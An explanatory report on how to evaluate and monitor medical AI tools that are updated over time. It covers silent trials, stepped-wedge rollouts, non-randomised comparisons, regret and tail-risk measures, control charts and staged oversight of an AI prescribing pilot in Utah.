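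If everyone has the same version of the model at any given time, there is no randomised comparison. The hospital can only compare one period with another, which is monitoring without a concurrent comparison group.

A compromise is to keep a small randomised group without the system. If a hospital with 6,000 patients a year withheld the system from 10% of them, and death rates were about 8% without it and 6% with it, a year's data would measure the difference to within about 23 deaths per 1,000. An equal split would measure it to within about 13. The small group would reveal serious harm but could easily miss a useful benefit. Withholding the system also becomes harder to justify as evidence grows that it works.

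### Regret and tail risk

In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) argues that statistical significance at deployment is not enough evidence for a system that keeps learning. Chakraborty proposes measures from finance and decision theory, including cumulative regret and tail risk, as a complement to randomised trials.

Regret is the harm that better decisions would have avoided, added up over time:

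R(T) = Σ [ℓ(aₜ) − ℓ(aₜ*)], summed over decisions t = 1 to T

Here ℓ is the loss, aₜ is the action taken and aₜ* is the action that would have been best in hindsight. Suppose the loss is the number of days in hospital, and a sepsis alert guides the care of four patients. The first stays nine days because treatment began late, but would have stayed five with the best decision. The second and third receive the best care. The fourth stays six days instead of four because unnecessary antibiotics caused a side effect. The regret is 4 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 6 days.

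Regret is a useful measure for learning systems because it includes the mistakes they make while they learn. Suppose mistakes by a fixed alert keep one patient in ten in hospital for an extra day, a total of 100 days over 1,000 patients. With a learning alert, one in four of the first 200 patients stays an extra day, but only one in 20 of the remaining 800 does, a total of 90 days. In a test at the end, the learning alert would make half as many mistakes as the fixed one, although its total so far is only ten days lower.

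Nobody observes ℓ(aₜ*) when the doctor did something else, so estimating regret, like estimating any treatment effect, requires randomised data or strong assumptions. Hindsight is also a harsh standard. One of Chakraborty's examples is a system that recommends watching slow-growing cancers instead of treating them early. A few will progress unexpectedly, and each will add regret, even if watching was the best choice given what doctors knew. It would be fairer to compare the system with the best rule doctors could have followed at the time.

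Chakraborty measures tail risk by the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which at the 95% level is the average loss among the worst 5% of cases. If one version delays treatment by an hour for each of 100 patients, and another delays it by 20 hours for five patients and not at all for the rest, the average delay is one hour for both, but the CVaR is one hour for the first and 20 hours for the second. A platform trial could drop versions whose CVaR exceeds a set limit, although the estimate would be rough, since the worst 5% of 600 patients is only 30 people.

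Chakraborty illustrates the approach by simulating a model's use over 12 months. The AUROC stays at about 0.83, while the calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.12 and the CVaR, a measure of tail risk, rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both exceed their safety limits by month 6. A calibration check alone would have caught the problem, so the simulation is weak evidence that hospitals also need to track tail risk.

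### Which designs researchers have used

No published platform trial appears to have used successive versions of a medical AI tool as its arms. Regret and tail risk have also so far only been proposed as standards of evidence for medical AI. *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes a lack of randomised trials of diagnostic systems that learn continuously.

Parts of dynamic deployment are already in use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes software that records the inputs, the model version and what the clinician did, and lets readers rate each AI output. These records would make it easier to run a trial of models that change over time, but they can't replace such a trial.

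*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is the protocol for another trial in which researchers plan to update the system during the study. The system uses a language model to answer questions from patients who have had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Researchers read every conversation daily, two experts check a random 20% of answers each week, and the team uses the errors they find to update the system weekly. Six months of this would produce about 26 versions, too many to evaluate separately, and any benefit would come from the software and the checking combined.

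The completed trial of text messages encouraging people to walk more, described earlier, tested an algorithm that kept learning. The algorithm used reinforcement learning to adjust its choice of messages as data on participants' steps came in. A group sent random messages and a control group ran alongside it throughout, so the comparison stayed valid while the algorithm changed. A sepsis alert that learned during its trial would need a far larger trial to show an effect on deaths.

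## Silent testing, staged rollout and monitoring

Few hospitals can run a trial large enough to show an effect on deaths, but most could test a tool on their own patients before staff rely on it, introduce it in stages and monitor the results. These methods usually cost less than a full trial and are better suited to tools that are updated. Without a fair comparison group, however, they show little about how the tool affects patients' health.

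### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a tool runs on live patient data, but the clinicians treating those patients cannot see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling that often goes away by itself, and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. It could spare other infants repeated and sometimes painful tests.

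The model's AUROC was 0.90 on past images that the team had kept out of training. The team ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new patients between August and December 2020, and the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and more often had the obstruction on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on whether the model also used age and side.

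More testing on the original images would not have revealed this fault, because those images were all in the right format. No infant's care depended on the model while it was failing.

In the second silent trial, the version of the model with age and side flagged 97% of the obstructed kidneys and correctly did not flag 54% of the others. About 73 flags were correct and 293 were false, so only one in five was right. But of the 345 or so kidneys it did not flag, only about two needed surgery, so the model would be more useful for reassurance than as a warning. The reference answer was whether the child eventually had an operation, so these figures measure agreement with the surgeons' decisions.

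Kwong and colleagues also checked for bias and found a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they could test. Some subgroups were very small, however. The model detected all six obstructed kidneys in girls, but six cases are too few to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

A silent trial can expose mistakes in how developers chose their data. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software that connects models to patient records, gives the example of developers who excluded patients based on information that only became available later. Suppose developers trained a sepsis model without the patients who went home within a day. In live use, nobody knows at admission which patients those will be, so the model has to score them too and may raise many false alarms.

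Silent trials also avoid the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier, because a prediction that the clinicians never see cannot affect the outcome.

For the same reason, a silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would notice the output, believe it or act on it. It can only set an upper limit on the benefit, by counting the flagged patients whom staff had not already treated, as the Michigan study did for Epic's first sepsis model.

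### The case for local testing

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is an international group that develops guidance for silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that a major gap in the evidence about medical AI is how well a tool works at the particular site that will use it. They want silent trials to cover more than accuracy. A hospital could also use one to choose the alert threshold, check data security, see how the tool fits staff routines, compare results between local groups of patients and ask patients what they think. CANAIRI calls this broader version a "translational trial". According to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), its main value for hospitals is that they can test a tool on their own systems and data before it affects their operations.

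The argument is convincing for tools that depend on local records. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model each needed a different threshold, and a fifth could not have worked out its own from published studies.

Small hospitals would find local testing harder. A hospital needs roughly 60 patients with the condition to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. A hospital that sees ten septic patients a month would need six months, and the vendor may release an update before the test ends. A shorter test would still catch a complete failure like the one in Toronto, so small hospitals could check for technical faults themselves and pool their accuracy results with similar hospitals.

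Current practice falls well short of what CANAIRI wants. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published since 2015 and found 75 that described a silent evaluation. Nearly all of the 75 reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had found. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent trials have no formal guidelines, and that Melissa McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, would like them to be mandatory. Making them mandatory would achieve little until guidelines exist, because a hospital could comply by reporting only an AUROC.

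### Switching hospitals on in random order

Once a tool passes its silent trial, a group of hospitals may introduce it one site at a time. If the order is random, the rollout is also a randomised trial with the stepped-wedge design mentioned earlier. The table shows an invented example with four hospitals. Each cell gives deaths per 1,000 patients and whether the tool is on.

| Hospital | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
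|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off, 100 | On, 85 | On, 80 | On, 75 | On, 70 |
| B | Off, 100 | Off, 95 | On, 80 | On, 75 | On, 70 |
| C | Off, 100 | Off, 95 | Off, 90 | On, 75 | On, 70 |
| D | Off, 100 | Off, 95 | Off, 90 | Off, 85 | On, 70 |

Even without the tool, deaths in these hospitals would fall by five per 1,000 patients each quarter. The tool prevents another ten per 1,000. The "off" cells average 95 deaths per 1,000 and the "on" cells average 75, so comparing the two averages would suggest that the tool prevents 20. That is double the true effect, because most of the "on" cells come late in the trial, when death rates are lower anyway. Comparing hospitals within the same quarter gives the correct answer of ten. Researchers also compare each hospital with its own earlier results, which helps when some hospitals have sicker patients than others.

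The design can still mislead if care improves faster in some hospitals than in others, especially when there are only four. It can also mislead if staff get better at using the tool with practice. In months 10 to 12, researchers judge the change at hospital C partly against results from hospital A. If A's results are still improving because its staff are learning, an analysis that assumes a constant effect can mistake that learning for a general trend and underestimate the tool's effect. Updates also complicate the analysis, because if the vendor releases a new version in month 10, hospital D never uses the old one.

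Manz, Parikh and colleagues used this design in 2020 to test a model that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die within six months. Oncologists received weekly emails listing their high-risk patients, feedback on how often they discussed patients' goals and wishes, and text reminders on the day of the appointment. They had these discussions in 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients when the programme was in place and 3.6% when it was not. Fosset and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that the result depended on workflow and clinicians' behaviour as well as on the model's accuracy. No group of oncologists received reminders without the predictions, so the trial cannot show how much the model contributed. The rate of discussions is also a measure of care rather than of patients' health.

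A stepped-wedge trial depends on each site being ready on its assigned date. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of software that helps general practitioners in Brazil's public health system read chest X-rays. The team activated the trial in October 2024, but by November 2025 only three of the 13 centres were ready to enrol patients. Data collection began in January 2026, and the team expects to release results by January 2027.

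### Comparisons without randomisation

When a hospital has switched a tool on for everybody, researchers can use an interrupted time series. They measure the outcome at many points before the change, project the trend forward and compare the projection with what happened. Suppose deaths per 1,000 patients fell from 105 to 100 to 95 over three quarters, and then to 80 in the first quarter with the tool. The projected figure was 90, so the estimated effect is ten fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. If the hospital also hired more nurses that quarter, any deaths they prevented would be wrongly attributed to the tool.

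*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) used a method of this kind to evaluate a sepsis alert in two emergency departments in San Diego. Among 6,217 patients with sepsis, deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than the model of past trends predicted (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. The period before the alert included the worst waves of Covid-19, while the period after it lasted only about five months. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but the effect of the pandemic is difficult to remove completely. The alert may also have changed which patients staff recognised as septic, as in the earlier example of the 250 mild cases.

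Researchers can also emulate a trial from routine records. They write the protocol for the trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, which courses of action they will compare and when follow-up starts. They then find patients in the records who fit each course of action and adjust for differences between the groups. One method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. The table shows how it works for 200 invented patients flagged by a sepsis alert.

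| Patients | Deaths if a doctor answered promptly | Deaths if not |
|---|---|---|
| 100 very ill | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| 100 less ill | 2 of 40 (5%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| All, unadjusted | 26 of 120 (22%) | 14 of 80 (18%) |
| All, weighted | 17.5% | 25% |

A prompt answer helps both kinds of patient, but it looks harmful in the unadjusted totals because doctors answer most quickly for the sickest. Weighting corrects this. Only 20 of the 100 very ill patients went without a prompt answer, so each of them counts five times, and each of the 80 who got one counts 1.25 times. Both columns then represent the same mix of 200 patients.

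Fosset and colleagues recommend such weighting for alerts that repeat, because a doctor's response to the first alert changes the vital signs that lead to the next one. The weighting fails if doctors almost always respond to alerts for the sickest patients, because there are then almost no similar patients with unanswered alerts to compare them with. It also cannot correct for anything missing from the records, such as a patient's grey skin or a short-staffed night shift.

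Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, but did not present it as an emulated trial. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Wards that confirm alerts promptly may also be better run, which would make the alert look more effective than it is. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study estimates the benefit of responding quickly rather than the benefit of the alert itself.

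*DEPLOYR* suggests another comparison, called regression discontinuity, for tools that show an alert only above a set risk score. Patients just below the threshold are nearly identical to those just above it, but only the second group gets the alert. If alerts start at a score of 60, and 8% of patients who score 59 die compared with 6% of those who score 60, the alert probably prevented about two deaths per 100 patients near the threshold. The method requires many patients with nearly equal scores. It also doesn't measure the alert's effect on patients at very high risk, who may have the most to gain.

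Health services often choose designs without randomisation. NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* reviews the plans for 13 technologies in a programme that ran from 2020 to 2024. Only two evaluations were randomised trials, and both randomised whole sites. The other 11 compared results before and after a site started using the tool, and some also used a similar site without the tool for comparison. Some teams did not randomise because hospitals had already installed the software, and others because they did not want to delay it.

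NHS England concludes that such designs suit AI better, partly because they allow updates. That reason is weaker than the practical ones, since a randomised trial can also allow updates if its protocol sets rules for them. In the before-and-after studies, other changes could also have affected the results. One hospital trust planned to upgrade its electronic record system during the study. A tool that analysed brain scans of stroke patients came with a platform that let doctors view the scans remotely, so any improvement might have come from sharing the images. The evaluators interviewed staff to help separate the effect of image sharing from that of the AI analysis.

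### Three kinds of follow-up

After a rollout, hospitals need to know whether the tool still works. Fosset and colleagues separate three activities that people often treat as one. Performance monitoring tracks the model, including its calibration, number of alerts and accuracy in different groups. Clinical impact monitoring tracks patient outcomes, such as deaths and length of stay, without a comparison group. Scientific evidence generation estimates how much the tool changes those outcomes, using a trial or one of the methods above.

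A hospital needs all three because accuracy and benefit can change independently. Suppose a sepsis alert's AUROC stays the same, and each year it flags 200 patients early enough for treatment to help. At first, staff act on 60% of those flags, and this saves one in ten of the patients they treat, or 12 lives a year. Two years later, staff are tired of false alarms and act on only 20%, so the alert saves four lives a year.

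The reverse can happen when a change in practice makes the alert go off falsely for many patients recovering from surgery. Performance monitoring then shows a clear fall in its PPV. If the nurses recognise these alerts as false and still act on the others, patients lose little of the benefit. The hospital should fix the alert anyway, since nurses who dismiss many false alerts may start to dismiss correct ones.

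Fosset and colleagues set out what should follow when a warning signal passes a limit that the hospital fixed in advance. The hospital first pauses the tool for the affected patients, or returns to an earlier version, and looks for the cause. The next step depends on what it needs to find out:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Calibration drifts within the set limits, with no measurable effect on patients | Continue monitoring |
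| It is unclear whether staff followed the agreed procedures | Audit how the hospital runs the tool |
| Accuracy falls in a way that may affect patients, for example in a vulnerable group | Run a trial, such as a stepped wedge, that measures both the corrected model's accuracy and a patient outcome |
| A major failure occurs, or the definition or treatment of the disease changes | Pause the tool everywhere and run a full trial of patient outcomes before it returns |

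New or high-risk tools would still need a trial before first use, but low-risk tools that have proved accurate elsewhere could go straight from a pilot to monitoring.

The scheme is useful because it makes hospitals decide in advance what counts as a problem. However, Fosset and colleagues leave each hospital to set the limits, and the last two responses are very demanding. A trial to detect a modest fall in deaths might need 20,000 patients or more, so a single hospital would often have to retire the tool or bring it back without the trial.

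### A sepsis model that drifts

Fosset and colleagues illustrate routine maintenance with a hypothetical sepsis model. Three months after its introduction, monitoring shows that its predicted risks no longer match the rate of sepsis in patients aged 70 and over. The hospital then takes five steps:

1. It turns off the alerts for patients aged 70 and over, who continue to receive standard care.
2. The oversight team finds that a change in staff routines has altered when data reach the model.
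3. Engineers recalibrate the model, after checking that the predetermined change control plan allows it.
4. The new version, 1.1, goes through fairness checks and a seven-day silent test.
5. Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0 for everybody, and the team checks its calibration every week.

Seven days is long enough to check that the software runs properly, but usually too short to confirm that its predictions are right. If 140 older patients come in that week and the model predicts that 10% of them will have sepsis, the team should expect 14 cases. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 21, so a model that underestimated the risk by a third could still appear accurate.

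Pausing the alerts is not always the safe choice either. If version 1.0 underestimated older patients' risk, it would have missed some cases, but the alerts it did raise were probably still worth answering. Lowering the alert threshold for these patients until the repair was ready might have protected them better than turning the alerts off. A pause makes more sense if the model overestimated their risk and gave the nurses too many false alarms to handle.

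The example also includes no trial, although Fosset and colleagues' rules seem to call for one when accuracy falls in a vulnerable group. By the end, the hospital knows that the predictions look accurate again, but not whether older patients benefit from them.

### Quality-improvement units

In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) propose that hospitals set up permanent units to do this work, called AI-QI units and modelled on the teams that already monitor infections and other measures of care. Each unit would include clinicians, administrators, IT staff, statisticians and the model's developers. Fosset and colleagues add a specialist in regulation and a patient representative.

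The units would borrow manufacturing's distinction between common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter in any process, and special-cause variation, which means something has changed. A control chart helps tell them apart by plotting a measure over time and raising an alarm when it passes a set limit.

Suppose 500 patients a month come under an alert and 30 of them usually die. With the common limit of three standard deviations, the chart raises an alarm only if deaths in one month rise above 46 or fall below 14. If something goes wrong and deaths rise to about 37 a month, this chart may not react for years. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess:

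Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + deaths in month t − 33)

The 33 is the usual number of monthly deaths plus a small allowance for chance, and the alarm sounds when S passes 21. If 38, 35, 37, 39, 36 and 37 patients die in six successive months, S is 5, 7, 11, 17, 20 and then 24, so the alarm sounds in the sixth month. By then, 42 more patients have died than expected, and the chart does not show whether the alert contributed to these extra deaths.

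Because outcomes are known so late, Feng and colleagues also recommend charting the model's input data, which are available immediately. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a model that predicted hospital admission from the emergency department became less accurate as patients' breathing rates and ways of arriving at hospital changed. But a change in the inputs doesn't always matter, and a chart that tracks dozens of them will produce false alarms. Feng and colleagues also suggest that the unit subscribe to the hospital's mailing lists, so that it hears about new treatment policies before they affect the model.

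Large teaching hospitals could probably staff such a unit, but many small ones could not. There is also little evidence on how well this works in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many papers recommending clear ownership, feedback channels and rules for retiring models, but few direct observations of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

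In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The state had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) reports that the software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

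A staged rollout resembles the cautious early phases of drug testing, but it gradually increases the software's independence instead of the dose. The first stage tests whether physicians agree with the software's prescriptions while they can still stop a bad one. If they find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These figures assume that physicians notice the errors, but a physician who has approved 80 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the next 20 less carefully.

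Checking a weekly sample gives much weaker protection. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1% of all prescriptions contain a serious error, they have only an 18% chance of seeing such an error in a given week. Weekly sampling may be acceptable for creams, which rarely do serious harm, but would be a poor model for software that prescribes blood thinners.

The staged reviews have no comparison group, so they cannot show whether patients' skin improves more or less than it would have after an ordinary visit. The reviewing physician can also miss a wrong diagnosis if they see only the information the software collected.

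A randomised trial would be fairly easy here, because acne is common and treatment usually shows its effect within a few months. Suppose half of patients improve with ordinary care, and researchers want to rule out an improvement rate 10 percentage points lower with the software. If the two kinds of care are equally good, the trial needs about 390 patients per arm, or 780 in total, not many more than the 500 in the pilot's first two stages.

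### Rapid evaluation in the UK

The NHS has struggled to evaluate AI as quickly as hospitals adopt it. In *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, Dixon (2026) writes that formal research in the service is usually good but not always fast or cheap, while hospitals' own evaluations vary widely in quality. She heads the independent charity the Health Foundation and sits on the national commission on regulating AI in health care. She warns that there are often strong incentives to overclaim the results of local evaluations, and wants common standards so that clinicians and patients can trust them.

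By October 2026, the Health Foundation was working with other organisations on faster ways to evaluate AI tools (Ereira, 2026, *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality*). The national commission's recommendations include monitoring AI throughout its working life instead of relying on a single approval (*Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*).

Recent experience suggests that analysis is seldom the slowest part of an evaluation. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (2026) reports a ten-month evaluation of software for reading chest scans in the English health service. Hospitals introduced the software later than planned, so the researchers could not study how staff used it, and the short timetable left no time to interview patients. NHS England recommends allowing at least two years to evaluate a tool at several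 sites, including several months to measure results before the tool is introduced and several more for staff to get used to it.

Some of that time is necessary, because a study that ends before staff are used to a tool will measure the wrong effect. Much of the rest is spent on paperwork. Disagreements over who could share which data were a major cause of delay in several of the 13 evaluations, and some hospitals required a new signature on the same agreement every year. Signing a standard data agreement before the software arrives would probably speed up evaluation more than any new statistical method.
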